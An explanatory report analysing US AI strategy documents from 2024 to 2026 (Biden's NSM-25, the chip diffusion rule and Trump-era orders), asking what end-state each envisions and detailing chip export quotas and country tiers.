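# End-states envisioned in official United States AI strategy documents

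## What are these documents, and what would count as an end-state in them?

Since October 2024, two American presidents and the Commerce Department have issued a series of documents about artificial intelligence (AI) that share the premise that the United States must get ahead of its rivals, above all China, and stay ahead. Being ahead can mean having better AI models, more computing power or more users of American products, depending on the document. Officials under President Biden generally wrote of leadership, while those under President Trump also write of dominance, which suggests a lead too large for any rival to contest. It is much less clear what officials expect the lead to bring about, or whether any condition would make the effort complete.

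The three central texts are a national security memorandum from President Biden, a Commerce Department rule on exports of AI chips, and a White House plan from President Trump's first year back in office. Several later documents replace or extend them.

| Date | Document | Issuer | Whom it binds | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2024 | National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) | President Biden | Federal departments and agencies | No. President Trump rescinded it on 5 June 2026 |
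| 15 January 2025 | "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion" (the diffusion rule) | Commerce Department | Exporters of advanced chips and some AI models | No. Commerce never enforced it and removed most of it on 19 November 2026 |
| 23 July 2025 | "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" (the Action Plan) | White House | Nobody | It never had legal force |
| 2 June 2026 | Executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" | President Trump | Federal agencies; companies take part voluntarily | Yes |
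| 5 June 2026 | National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) | President Trump | National security agencies, and their suppliers through contracts | Yes |
| By November 2026 | Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence" | President Trump | Federal agencies | Yes |
| 19 November 2026 | Interim final rule on remote access to advanced chips | Commerce Department | Exporters, data-centre operators, chip manufacturers | Yes, with public comments open until 19 January 2027 |

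None of the three central texts is binding today, apart from some remnants of the diffusion rule. They are still the fullest statements of what each administration wanted from a lead in AI.

### Who has to obey them

A presidential memorandum is an instruction from the President to his own officials. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) has fifteen addressees, from the Secretary of State to the National Cyber Director, and most of its tasks have deadlines of 90 or 120 days. Its closing provisions give nobody a right to enforce it against the government in court, but it can affect companies through their contracts. Agency heads must, as far as the law permits, terminate contracts with firms that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*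 (2026), expects those policies to reappear as contract requirements.

NSM-25 took the same form. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024) presented it as the first national security memorandum on AI, with directions for the government itself. Part of it was classified. CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, a briefing from a Washington research institute, reports that Maher Bitar, a National Security Council official, had announced this in June 2024. President Trump likewise ordered a classified annex to NSPM-11. Officials may therefore have written down an end-state in the classified parts, which a reading of the public texts would miss.

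An executive order, like a memorandum, directs the executive branch, and a later president can revoke it with a signature. The main formal difference is that executive orders of general effect must appear in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, while a president may keep a memorandum out of it. The order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for assessing the cyber capabilities of advanced models, as Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) recounts. Because of Executive Order 14434, officials now write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "Artificial Intelligence". An "SI chip" in a Commerce text of November 2026 is therefore an AI chip, and the phrase implies nothing about machines surpassing people.

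Export controls are binding rules that require a government licence before anyone may send listed goods or technology abroad, and breaking them can bring civil or criminal penalties. Congress authorised the present system in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the Commerce Department runs it through its Bureau of Industry and Security. An agency making an ordinary rule publishes a proposal, collects comments and then issues a final version. An interim final rule takes legal force first, and the public comments afterwards. The 2018 Act allows this for export controls, as the Bureau explains in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). The agency named on a rule may not have written it. According to the Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security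 Council wrote and directed the rule of November 2026.

A plan's recommendation binds a company only if someone turns it into a rule, a contract term or a law, and that step can fail. On 26 February 2026, when the Action Plan was seven months old, the Bureau sent the White House budget office a final rule entitled "AI Action Plan Implementation". It withdrew the rule about two weeks later, so the rule did not take effect, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported. The official summary described something narrower than the title suggested, a partial repeal of the diffusion rule and a simpler replacement.

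The diffusion rule, by contrast, had full legal force but almost no effect. It entered the regulations in January 2025, but exporters had 120 days before they had to comply, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advanced Compute Resources*. On 13 May 2025, two days before that period ended, Commerce announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A year later the rule was still on the books. GAO, Congress's audit office, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress before it could take effect. Exporters still had to weigh the risk of penalties, because the time limit for bringing a case is five years, as the law firm Pillsbury warned its clients. Commerce completed the repeal only in November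 2026. It kept some pieces of the rule, including the worldwide reach of a provision covering foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Why the documents reach for chips

An AI service rests on several layers, which officials call the technology stack. According to the White House's NSPM-11, these include chips, servers and cloud services, the systems that prepare data, the models themselves, their security measures, and the applications that people use. Most of these layers are hard to stop at a border. A trained model is a file of numbers called model weights, and anyone with a copy can run it. Methods travel in papers and in people's heads. Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects, a few firms make the best ones, and officials can refuse a licence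 for a shipment. They are also indispensable, because training and running a frontier model (a general-purpose model near the best performance of its time) both take enormous amounts of computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) justifies the controls on the grounds that a rival could use models built on that power to develop more effective weapons, run coordinated cyber-espionage and spread disinformation.

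Computing power can also be counted. Commerce uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of 2023, performs roughly 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, for a TPP of about 15,800. Under the November 2026 rule, an exporter needs a licence to supply a data centre that it knows will provide more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, to companies headquartered in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. The rule exists because a control on shipments alone would still let a Chinese company rent, in a third country, the chips it was not allowed to buy.

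Morrison Foerster describes a halting but steady expansion of controls since October 2022, intended to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can obtain for frontier models. Officials can also change the terms on which they grant licences, as they did for certain semiconductors in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). A government can use these powers to set, at least roughly, how far behind a rival should be. The purpose of that gap and how long it should last are separate decisions.

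### "As large of a lead as possible"

Sullivan (2022) announced a change in the thinking behind the chip controls on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first of them. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, a speech to a technology summit in Washington, he said the United States had to revisit its habit of seeking only a "relative" advantage. Under that "sliding scale" approach, staying a couple of generations ahead was enough. For foundational technologies "such as advanced logic and memory chips", he said, the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible".

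Suppose American firms make the tenth generation of a chip and policy requires a lead of two generations. Exporters may then sell the eighth. When American firms make the eleventh, exporters may sell the ninth. The lead stays constant, and anyone can check whether it exists. If the aim is instead the largest possible lead, American progress gives no reason to raise the export limit, and no lead is large enough. Cost, allies' patience and the rival's own efforts may limit the lead in practice, but these are obstacles to the policy's aim.

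Sullivan applied the phrase to chips, so extending it to AI as a whole goes beyond what he said. He did include AI among the computing technologies that he grouped with biotechnology and clean energy as fields where leadership was "a national security imperative". He wanted the lead so that emerging technologies would work for democracies and their security, but he did not describe a point at which the United States would have done enough.

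### Goals and end-states

The Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021) defines an end state as "the set of required conditions that defines achievement of the commander’s objectives". These conditions must be described precisely enough for a commander to tell when they have not yet been met. Civilian departments don't have to plan this way, and a looser definition is enough for government policy: an end-state is the lasting condition that a policy is supposed to bring about, as distinct from the steps taken to reach it.

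"Stay ahead" does not meet even the looser definition. It describes a position relative to rivals who are also advancing, so a government can succeed at it every year without getting any closer to finishing. A deadline is not an end-state either. In November 2025 the Bureau suspended one of its export rules for exactly a year, and when the year was up it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. Companies could tell from the date when to check the rule again, but not what conditions would have to be met by then.

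An end-state can be a condition to maintain, so a policy can have one even in a great-power rivalry with no set end date. Richard Fontaine, who heads a Washington think tank, described the American competitions with Russia and China as "indefinite" in CNAS (2022). A central bank with a 2 per cent inflation target never finishes its work either, but it can state the condition it wants, measure how far inflation is from the target, and explain what it will do when inflation is above or below the target. An AI policy could do the same without forecasting the end of the rivalry with China.

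Five questions bring this out, and the chapters that follow put them to each document:

1. What condition does the government seek?
2. How would it measure success?
3. What does it intend to use the lead for?
4. What place would rivals and partners have?
5. What would bring the policy to an end?

The Gulf War of 1991 is an example of full answers, and it began with a paper of the same type as NSM-25. In National Security Directive 54, signed on 15 January 1991, President George H. W. Bush set out the aims of the war against Iraq, which had invaded Kuwait the previous August. He sought the complete withdrawal of Iraqi forces from Kuwait and the return of Kuwait's legitimate government. Success was measurable because observers could check whether Iraqi troops had left. American military superiority was a means to that result, and a further aim was to protect American citizens abroad. Kuwait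 would be sovereign again, and Iraq would keep its territory. Replacing Iraq's leadership was not initially an aim, but under the directive it would become an explicit objective if Iraq used chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, supported terrorist acts against the United States or its coalition partners, or destroyed Kuwait's oil fields. Operations would end once Bush had determined that the United States had met its objectives. He halted the offensive on 28 February, six weeks after the bombing began.

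Another aim in the directive was to promote the security and stability of the Persian Gulf. Bush set no test for whether that aim had been met, and American aircraft were still patrolling over Iraq when the next war began in 2003.

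## What did the 2024 national security memorandum say American leadership was for?

In Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, his main directive on AI, President Biden ordered his staff to write a memorandum on how the military and intelligence agencies should handle the technology. A year later he signed NSM-25, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It has 26 addressees, from the Vice President to the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency. Shaw (2025), in *The National Security Memo on AI*, counted more than 80 tasks that the memorandum requires of agencies.

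Officials told Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston of CSIS that early Cold War strategy papers had directly inspired the memorandum. Allen and Goldston give the example of NSC-68, in which President Truman's advisers recommended a huge arms build-up against the Soviet Union in 1950. The advisers expected the build-up to convince Soviet leaders that their plans would fail, which would make workable agreements possible, and they hoped the Soviet system would eventually change. The 2024 memorandum contains no comparable account of how American strength would alter the rivalry, although one of its objectives comes close to describing an end-state.

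### Three objectives and a standard for success

In section 2, Biden set three objectives:

- The United States must lead the world's development of safe, secure and trustworthy AI. It must remain the most attractive destination for talented people and the home of the most sophisticated computing facilities.
- The government must put powerful AI to work for national security, with safeguards.
- The government must keep cultivating a "stable and responsible framework" for international AI governance, together with a wide range of allies and partners, to manage the risks and promote benefits worldwide.

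International governance is the closest thing in the memorandum to an end-state, because a working set of international rules would be a lasting condition in which other countries had a part. By contrast, leading the world's development of AI is a position relative to others, and using AI is a means to further ends.

Biden also said that success would be judged both by "the preeminence of United States technology and innovation" and by American "leadership in developing effective global norms" and work in institutions rooted in international law, human rights and democratic values. By this standard, the United States would succeed only partly if it had the best models in the world but no part in making the rules for them.

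Officials had some ways to check American preeminence in AI. Biden defined a frontier model by its results on widely accepted public benchmarks or similar assessments, so officials could rank American models against foreign ones. He also told the head of the National Economic Council, which coordinates economic policy in the White House, to assess the American AI industry's competitive advantage within 180 days. The assessment could cover chips, capital, skilled workers, computing power and electricity. It might have shown how far ahead American companies were, but Biden set no target for the size of their lead. In *Noteworthy* (2024), a line-by-line commentary by researchers at the Center for a New American Security, Vivek Chilukuri welcomed the assessment. He added that the government had no standing capability for such comparisons and often discovered too late that it had fallen behind.

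It is harder to check whether norms are effective. A norm works if it changes how governments behave, and Biden gave no test for that. His officials pointed to the number of supporters. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, the speech that launched the memorandum, Sullivan (2024) cited two texts that are not legally binding, an American declaration on military AI that more than 50 countries had endorsed and a United Nations resolution on AI that had passed unanimously with China as a co-sponsor.

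The pursuit of preeminence can also hinder leadership on norms. Geoffrey Gertz, another of the CNAS commentators, pointed out that American limits on which countries could import advanced chips had made several of them fear that Washington alone would decide who got advanced AI. He said this fear had strengthened the push for "sovereign AI", meaning national capabilities that depend less on American technology. Gertz wanted the government to show credibly that it would not overuse export controls to "hoard AI capabilities". Biden did not say which aim should take priority if a measure protected the American lead but lost the trust of other countries.

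### Reasons for staying ahead

In section 1(f), Biden warned that if the government did not act with "responsible speed", it risked losing ground to strategic competitors. He said that ceding the technological edge would harm American security, undermine foreign policy, and erode safety, human rights and democratic norms worldwide. These are reasons not to fall behind, but they don't establish whether the country needs a wide lead, a narrow one or only parity.

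According to section 3(a), leadership would benefit the United States by making military and intelligence applications possible, bringing economic growth and helping to avoid "strategic surprise", such as a rival's sudden use of a capability that American forces had not prepared for. Technological leadership would also benefit the world by enabling "like-minded entities" to reduce the risks of misuse and accidents together, to prevent the unchecked spread of digital authoritarianism, and to prioritize vital research.

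These uses require quite different kinds of lead. Economic growth comes largely from using AI, so a country in second place can benefit too. To avoid surprise, officials need to know what the newest systems can do before a rival fields them. A small lead might be enough, and good intelligence could help. The spread of digital authoritarianism depends heavily on whose systems other countries buy, so market share may matter more than having the best model.

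The link between a lead and fewer accidents is less obvious. A country that is well ahead might have time to test its systems carefully without losing first place, or it might have the bargaining power to get others to adopt its safety rules. Biden did not say which he had in mind. If he had, officials could have asked how many months of lead the testing required, and known when they had enough. His policy was to "preserve and expand" American advantages, which has no upper limit, like Sullivan's goal two years earlier of the largest possible lead in chips.

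Paul Scharre of CNAS wrote that America's lead in AI was worth little if its best laboratories were 18 to 24 months ahead of Chinese competitors but the Pentagon was 5 to 10 years behind the private sector in adopting the technology. This holds even on the figures most favourable to the United States, a two-year lead and a five-year delay. American forces would be using technology from five years ago, a level Chinese laboratories would have reached three years ago. A Chinese force that adopted its own country's technology in less than three years would therefore have better systems.

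In the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach to Harnessing the Power* (2024), held the day before the memorandum was published, a Biden administration official warned that failing to adopt American technology could expose the country to strategic surprise by rivals such as China. This concern explains why so much of the memorandum covers hiring, purchasing and shared computing. It also means that the administration did not consider a lead in AI research enough for the policy to succeed.

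### A place for partners and competitors

Biden proposed to share some AI capabilities with allies. In section 4.1(h) he wrote that the government must invest in developing and deploying AI jointly with "select allies and partners". The Defense Department had 150 days to study whether this was feasible and list potential countries. Agencies reviewing their policies also had to consider what stopped them from sharing AI models with allies. These are the text's strongest provisions for sharing, but Biden justified them by the advantages over competitors that the United States gains from its allies. Sharing would extend the American lead to selected allies without narrowing the gap with other countries.

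In section 5(b), the memorandum promises to promote "equitable access to AI's benefits" for the rest of the world. Access to benefits is narrower than access to the technology, since a hospital can use an AI service without its government owning advanced chips or holding a model's weights. Sullivan made a similar distinction in his speech when he promised other countries broad access to computing power "that lies behind the bleeding-edge" but could still transform health, agriculture and manufacturing.

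The memorandum presents competitors mainly as a threat. Section 3.2 is about protecting American companies from espionage, insider threats and investments made to acquire technology. Allen and Goldston of CSIS noted that the public text does not name China, but they read most of it as a plan to outcompete China. Biden did not say whether, if the plan worked, he wanted China to be permanently behind, free to compete under common rules, or a party to agreements on the most dangerous uses of AI.

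Section 5(a) offers a clue in its choice of precedents. Biden placed AI in a line of American contributions to international order, running from the nonproliferation regimes for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons to the governance of the internet. AI, he wrote, would likewise need new global norms and coordination mechanisms. The precedents differ a great deal in what they required of the United States:

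- **Biological and chemical weapons.** The conventions of 1972 and 1993 ban these weapons for every member. The United States had to give up its own, and it finished destroying its declared chemical stockpile in July 2023.
- **Nuclear weapons.** Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five countries could keep their arsenals for the time being. The other members renounced such weapons. In return they received a right to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.
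- **The internet.** The Commerce Department long supervised the system of names and addresses that makes the internet work. In 2014 it announced that it would give up this role, and it published the conditions a successor arrangement had to meet. One was that no government or intergovernmental body could take its place. The handover followed in October 2016.

Each of these arrangements included terms the United States accepted or a role it gave up. Biden named no equivalent for AI. In section 4.2(a) he wanted "broad international support for rules and norms that reinforce the United States' approach", which suggests that other governments would mostly adopt rules made in Washington. Section 5 is more open, since it also provides for work through the United Nations, the Group of 7 and technical bodies. Neither section lists anything the United States would limit in exchange for a competitor's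 restraint.

### Looking for a stopping point

The operational sections might still contain a condition for relaxing the policy. Section 3.3, on safety, is the most likely place, because an alarming discovery about AI could be a reason to slow down or cooperate with a rival. Biden made the AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body, the government's main contact for AI developers. Within 180 days, the institute was to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests would examine whether a model could help with cyberattacks, speed up the development of chemical or biological weapons, behave maliciously on its own, or automate the development of other models that could do these things. The National Security Agency would run classified tests for cyber threats, and the Energy Department would do the same for nuclear and radiological risks.

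If the Institute or another agency found that a model could significantly harm public safety, the Institute would tell the developer and recommend ways to reduce the risk. It would also summarise its findings for the President at least once a year, and the Energy Department would advise him whether nuclear risks called for corrective action. These steps all concern particular models, and no test result would oblige the government to share safety methods with a competitor, seek an agreement or reconsider how large a lead it wanted. Biden gave preserving American leadership as one of the reasons for testing.

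Section 4 limits what agencies may do with AI. Biden ordered that a companion document, the "Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security", list prohibited and high-impact uses. Among other things, the Framework prohibits removing humans from actions critical to the President's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Allen and Goldston thought this topic had probably come up when American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024. A rival could match this restraint, so it could be a starting point for common rules. But the United States adopted it alone, and its pursuit of the lead did not depend on how anyone responded. Officials would periodically review whether the Framework's treatment of risks needed adjusting, but no similar review applied to the three objectives.

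Section 6 set no end date for its reporting requirements. Seven departments and offices, including State, Defense and Commerce, had to report to the President within 270 days and then every year "for at least the next 5 years". They had to account for their activities and plan further action. A department could therefore report that it had hired the engineers and written the guidance without being asked whether the lead was large enough or had produced better norms. The reports would have been useful for checking whether agencies were following the President's instructions, but not whether the policy had achieved its aim.

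Biden described the memorandum's classified annex as covering additional sensitive issues, including how to counter adversaries' use of AI. An official on the White House call said that it "primarily addresses adversary threats". Plans for responding to a Chinese breakthrough, or for a negotiated limit, would fit that description, but nothing in it suggests that the annex contains them. An end-state would also more naturally appear in the statement of objectives than in an annex about threats.

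### How Sullivan and the analysts described the aims

Sullivan presented the memorandum to rising military and intelligence officials at the National Defense University on the day of its release. He divided it into securing American leadership in AI, harnessing AI for national security and strengthening international partnerships. He warned that the American lead was "not guaranteed". Near the end he said the work would require "constant thinking, constant rethinking, constant innovation", which sounds more like a permanent effort than a contest with a result. He ended by promising that together they would "win the competition for the 21st century", but he did not describe what winning would look like.

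Sullivan also gave a reason for leaving the future open. Some of the experts he had consulted expected AI to keep improving exponentially, with a historic technological shift possible within the decade. Others thought it had reached a plateau or soon would, so that applying existing systems would matter most. He argued that policy had to be ready for the whole range. This is a fair argument against a single forecast of the world in 2030, but a weaker one against conditional aims. Sullivan could have said what the United States would want from China if AI began to improve very fast or if progress stalled.

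Sullivan's tone on China was warmer than the memorandum's. He said the United States should always be willing to talk with China about AI, to understand risks and correct misperceptions, though this did not lessen his concern about Chinese repression and disinformation. Such talks make a rivalry safer, but Sullivan did not suggest that they would lead to a settlement.

Sullivan, his colleagues and the analysts described the third objective, international governance, differently. Sullivan's speech treated it as a matter of partnerships. An official on the White House call mentioned international governance early on, but in the closing summary the third principle was a set of clear rules that would help agencies adopt AI faster. Allen and Goldston of CSIS took governance to mean primarily who in the American government may decide how to use AI, and they gave the international commitment one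 sentence. They did think the memorandum finally explained to allies why Washington had imposed such drastic controls on chips. The strategic importance of frontier AI had been a largely unstated reason for those controls.

Shaw, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, read the memorandum as describing a great-power competition that was fundamentally a struggle for technological supremacy. Sam Howell of CNAS said more about what supremacy would be for, arguing that the first country to develop and deploy technologies such as AI would have the upper hand in deciding whether they were used to protect democratic values or to undermine them. Her argument connects a technological lead to an outcome more directly than Biden did in section 3(a), but it assumes that the advantage of being first lasts. That is doubtful for a technology that rivals can copy, steal or reproduce within a couple of years.

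### A memorandum without its parent order

Biden left office 88 days after signing NSM-25. By then, only two of its public tasks with deadlines had come due: creating a working group on purchasing and a coordination group of agencies' chief AI officers. As Chilukuri had remarked, everything with a later deadline depended on the next administration.

On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). NSM-25 remained in effect, because a signed memorandum stands until a president withdraws it. But the revocation left gaps in the memorandum. For example, NSM-25 defined many of its terms by citing the revoked order instead of writing the definitions out.

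Trump put the memorandum under two reviews in his first week. In Executive Order 14148 he gave his National Security Advisor 45 days to recommend which of Biden's national security memoranda to rescind. Three days later, in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), he ordered a review of everything officials had done under Executive Order 14110, to find whatever might obstruct his new policy of "global AI dominance". That review covered NSM-25, because Biden had opened the memorandum by saying that it fulfilled a directive in Executive Order 14110. On 14 March, Trump cancelled more of Biden's directives in the White House's *Executive Order 14236* (2025), including two national security memoranda, on the foreign policy workforce and on arms transfers, but not NSM-25. WilmerHale's *Assessing Throughlines in the Trump Administration’s AI Regulatory Approach* (2025), a briefing of 2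 April, still listed NSM-25 among the directives in effect.

The memorandum remained formally in force, but this is weak evidence that agencies were following all of it. Shaw had pointed out in January that a president could, without publishing anything, tell agency heads to stop carrying out parts of the memorandum. He expected the provisions on bias and discrimination to go first and those against foreign threats to continue. Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance in June 2026. By then only the first annual report to the President had come due, in July 2025.

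### The strategy due on 21 February 2025

In section 5(c), Biden gave the State Department 120 days to produce a strategy for advancing international norms on AI, a task that fell to the new administration. The strategy might have supplied part of what the memorandum lacked. It had to cover relations with allies, work in international institutions and, unusually for this text, "guidance on engaging with competitors". Bill Drexel of CNAS singled out that phrase because it raised the question of what to do about China. He wrote that AI had been one of the few subjects of dialogue between the two governments, but that the talks had not yet led to tangible action.

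The State Department does not appear to have published the strategy, and there is no public sign that anyone finished it. An internal version may exist, since Biden did not require publication, though he had told officials to make the companion Framework public as far as feasible. The department's *US International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy* (2024) is a different document, issued in May, more than five months before the memorandum. In it the department linked leadership in digital technology to the "free, open, secure, and prosperous world" that Biden had set as his general foreign policy vision.

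By the deadline, the State Department would have had little to build on. Biden had wanted the new norms to be as consistent as possible with Executive Order 14110, which Trump had revoked, and with a White House budget office memorandum that Trump had ordered rewritten. The Trump administration was dismantling the United States Agency for International Development, one of the bodies the department had to work with. On 11 February, ten days before the strategy was due, Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

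Even a finished strategy might not have defined the end-state, because Biden asked for guidance on dealing with competitors but not on what agreement with them would justify giving up part of the lead. The strategy could at least have specified which norms the United States wanted China to accept. Officials could then have judged the "effective global norms" of section 2 against them.

The Trump administration has since moved away from that half of Biden's standard. In June 2026 it opposed working with international governing bodies on AI frameworks, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026), though a senior State Department official said talks with allies on some issues were continuing. The White House still planned to shape global norms by maintaining and extending America's technological superiority.

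## What distribution of computing power did the diffusion rule aim at, and for how long?

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the diffusion rule. In NSM-25, Biden had called for preserving the American lead in AI but had not specified how large a lead. The diffusion rule set numerical limits on where advanced chips could go, including the share of its computing power that an American company could place in any single foreign country. These limits show how officials wanted the world's computing power distributed, although the officials never stated that distribution as a goal.

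The Bureau of Industry and Security gave security as its main reason for the rule in the preamble to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It feared that advanced models would help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons and help governments watch their own citizens. It also expected large economic and social benefits from the same models "in the hands of validated entities operating under secure conditions". The Bureau therefore wanted the chips to spread, but mainly to buyers that the US government had vetted.

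### Three groups of countries

The rule required a licence to send the most advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. How easily an exporter could get a licence, or do without one, depended on the destination country. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces the rule's text in an online archive of AI laws.

The top group consisted of the United States and 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Exporters did not need a licence to supply companies that were both located and headquartered within the group. The buyer had to certify once that it would not pass the chips to companies from outside the group or rent them to such companies for training the most advanced models.

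The bottom group consisted of the countries under American arms embargoes, plus Macau. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 embargoed countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. Officials would refuse licences by default. This also applied to these countries' companies abroad, so a Chinese company's data centre in Portugal faced the same treatment as one in Shanghai.

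Every other country belonged to the middle group, which had well over a hundred members, including India, Brazil, Israel, Switzerland, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The top list left out 17 of the European Union's 27 members, including Poland, a NATO ally. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) described this group as the surprising part of the rule, because the United States was limiting chip sales to countries it did not consider adversaries.

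### Quotas, small orders and approved operators

Each middle-group country had a single quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. Officials would presume approval of licences until the country reached its quota and refuse them after that, so a country that used up its quota in 2025 would get nothing more in 2026. Chips that had arrived before 2025 did not count towards the quota. If a government gave the United States assurances about security, the Bureau could raise its country's quota by up to 100 per cent.

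The quota of 790 million TPP was equal to about 49,900 Nvidia H100s, which have a TPP of 15,832 each. It covered only about 21,900 of Nvidia's next model, the B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000. Better chips therefore gave a country no extra computing power under the quota, because it reached the limit with fewer of them. The American company xAI had opened a data centre in Memphis in September 2024 with about 100,000 H100s, twice the ordinary three-year quota of a country such as India.

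The rule exempted small orders, so a buyer outside the embargoed group could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence and without using up the national quota. According to the White House fact sheet that accompanied the rule, the overwhelming majority of chip orders were this small, especially those from universities and hospitals. But the number of orders doesn't show where most of the computing power goes, because one order for 100,000 H100s contains as many chips as about 59 orders at the limit.

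Large data centres could avoid the national quota if the Bureau approved their owners in advance. There were two kinds of approval:

- **National approval** let a company from the top or middle group build in one named country. Its limit rose by the quarter, from 633 million TPP at the start of 2025 to 5.064 billion in 2027, an eightfold increase.
- **Universal approval** was open only to companies from the United States and the 18 allies. It let them build almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries, as long as they kept to certain percentages.

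| Route to a middle-group country | Limit | In H100s | In B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer | 26.9 million TPP a year | 1,700 | 750 |
| Ordinary licences, per country | 790 million TPP, 2025–2027 | 49,900 | 21,900 |
| The same, with a government agreement | Up to 1.58 billion TPP, 2025–2027 | 99,800 | 43,900 |
| National approval, per company and country | 5.064 billion TPP by 2027 | 319,900 | 140,700 |
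| Universal approval, per company and country | 7% of the company's computing power | No fixed number | No fixed number |

Under the conditions for approval, server halls could have no windows, and guards had to patrol around the clock unless an alarm system would bring a response within 15 minutes. A company seeking national approval had to explain how it could prove that its chips had stayed in the country, for example by timing signals to nearby servers. Both kinds of operator, including middle-group companies that wanted hundreds of thousands of American chips, had to show that they no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from Chinese companies.

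### The licence for model weights

The Bureau also introduced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of some AI models. It applied to closed-weight models (those whose developers do not publish the weights) trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Officials would refuse a licence by default if the recipient was headquartered outside the top group.

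A middle-group country's ordinary quota could have been enough to train such a model. If a large training run achieved 40 per cent of the chips' maximum speed, 50,000 H100s would reach 10^26 operations in about 58 days. This helps explain why the Bureau added restrictions beyond the quota. Approved operators needed separate permission to train a controlled model outside the top group. The Bureau also claimed authority over models trained abroad on chips that fell under its rules, so under the weights control a company with ordinary licences could need another licence to transfer its model's weights to another company.

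Unusually, the Bureau allowed the threshold to rise as open models improved. The control did not cover a model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open model on widely used benchmarks, whether that model's publisher was American or Chinese. Companies in the middle group could therefore train and receive closed models up to the level of the best open ones, while the Bureau restricted more capable ones.

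This resembles the sliding scale that Sullivan rejected for advanced chips in 2022. If open models caught up with closed ones, the control would cover almost nothing. The Bureau included no such adjustment in the chip quotas.

### Where a company could put a million chips

Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes the diffusion rule as a combination of "relative shares and absolute caps". The shares applied to companies with universal approval.

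The company must keep at least 500,000 of its chips in the United States. It may put no more than 250,000 outside the United States and the 18 allies, and no more than 70,000 in any one middle-group country. To use its full allowance in the middle group, it would have to build in at least four of those countries. It could then put another 250,000 chips in allied countries.

A French company with the same approval and the same million chips would have to keep 750,000 in the top group. It could put all of those in France or in the United States, because only American companies had to keep half of their computing power at home.

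The limits would grow with the company. If the American firm doubled in size, it could place 140,000 chips in Brazil instead of 70,000, but it would also have to keep a million in the United States. Brazil's maximum share would still be 7 per cent. All American companies with universal approval could together place at most 7 per cent of their combined chips in Brazil, since each company is held to that share.

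These percentages imply a lasting hierarchy. The United States would host at least half of its largest approved companies' computing power. Close allies could obtain chips freely and train frontier models. Middle-group countries would host a minority of the capacity and mostly run models that others had trained, and embargoed countries would get as little as possible. This goal is more definite than Sullivan's "as large of a lead as possible", because approved companies had to report their chip holdings twice a year, and officials could then compare the actual distribution with the percentages.

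The rule fixed the ranking of the three groups much more firmly than the amount of computing power in any one middle-group country. The Bureau set no maximum number of national approvals, and each could bring a country another 320,000 H100s by 2027. Two approved companies in the Emirates could therefore have owned 640,000, more than six times the doubled national quota. The Bureau could have granted approvals to let a favoured country grow far beyond what the percentages suggest, or withheld them to limit another's growth.

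### "American rails"

In the White House fact sheet, officials said it was essential that "the world’s AI runs on American rails". They also warned against moving AI offshore and promised to strengthen allies while "keeping frontier training at home". These aims are compatible if frontier models are trained in the United States and used abroad. For example, hospitals in Brazil could run American models on American chips, perhaps in a São Paulo data centre owned by an American company, while the company developed its next model in Texas.

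A railway's owner can set terms for everyone who runs trains on the track. The metaphor therefore suggests more than a large market share, since other countries would depend on technology that Washington could withhold. According to the fact sheet, Washington would also use this position to require governments that wanted a doubled quota to align their export controls, clean energy and technology security with American efforts.

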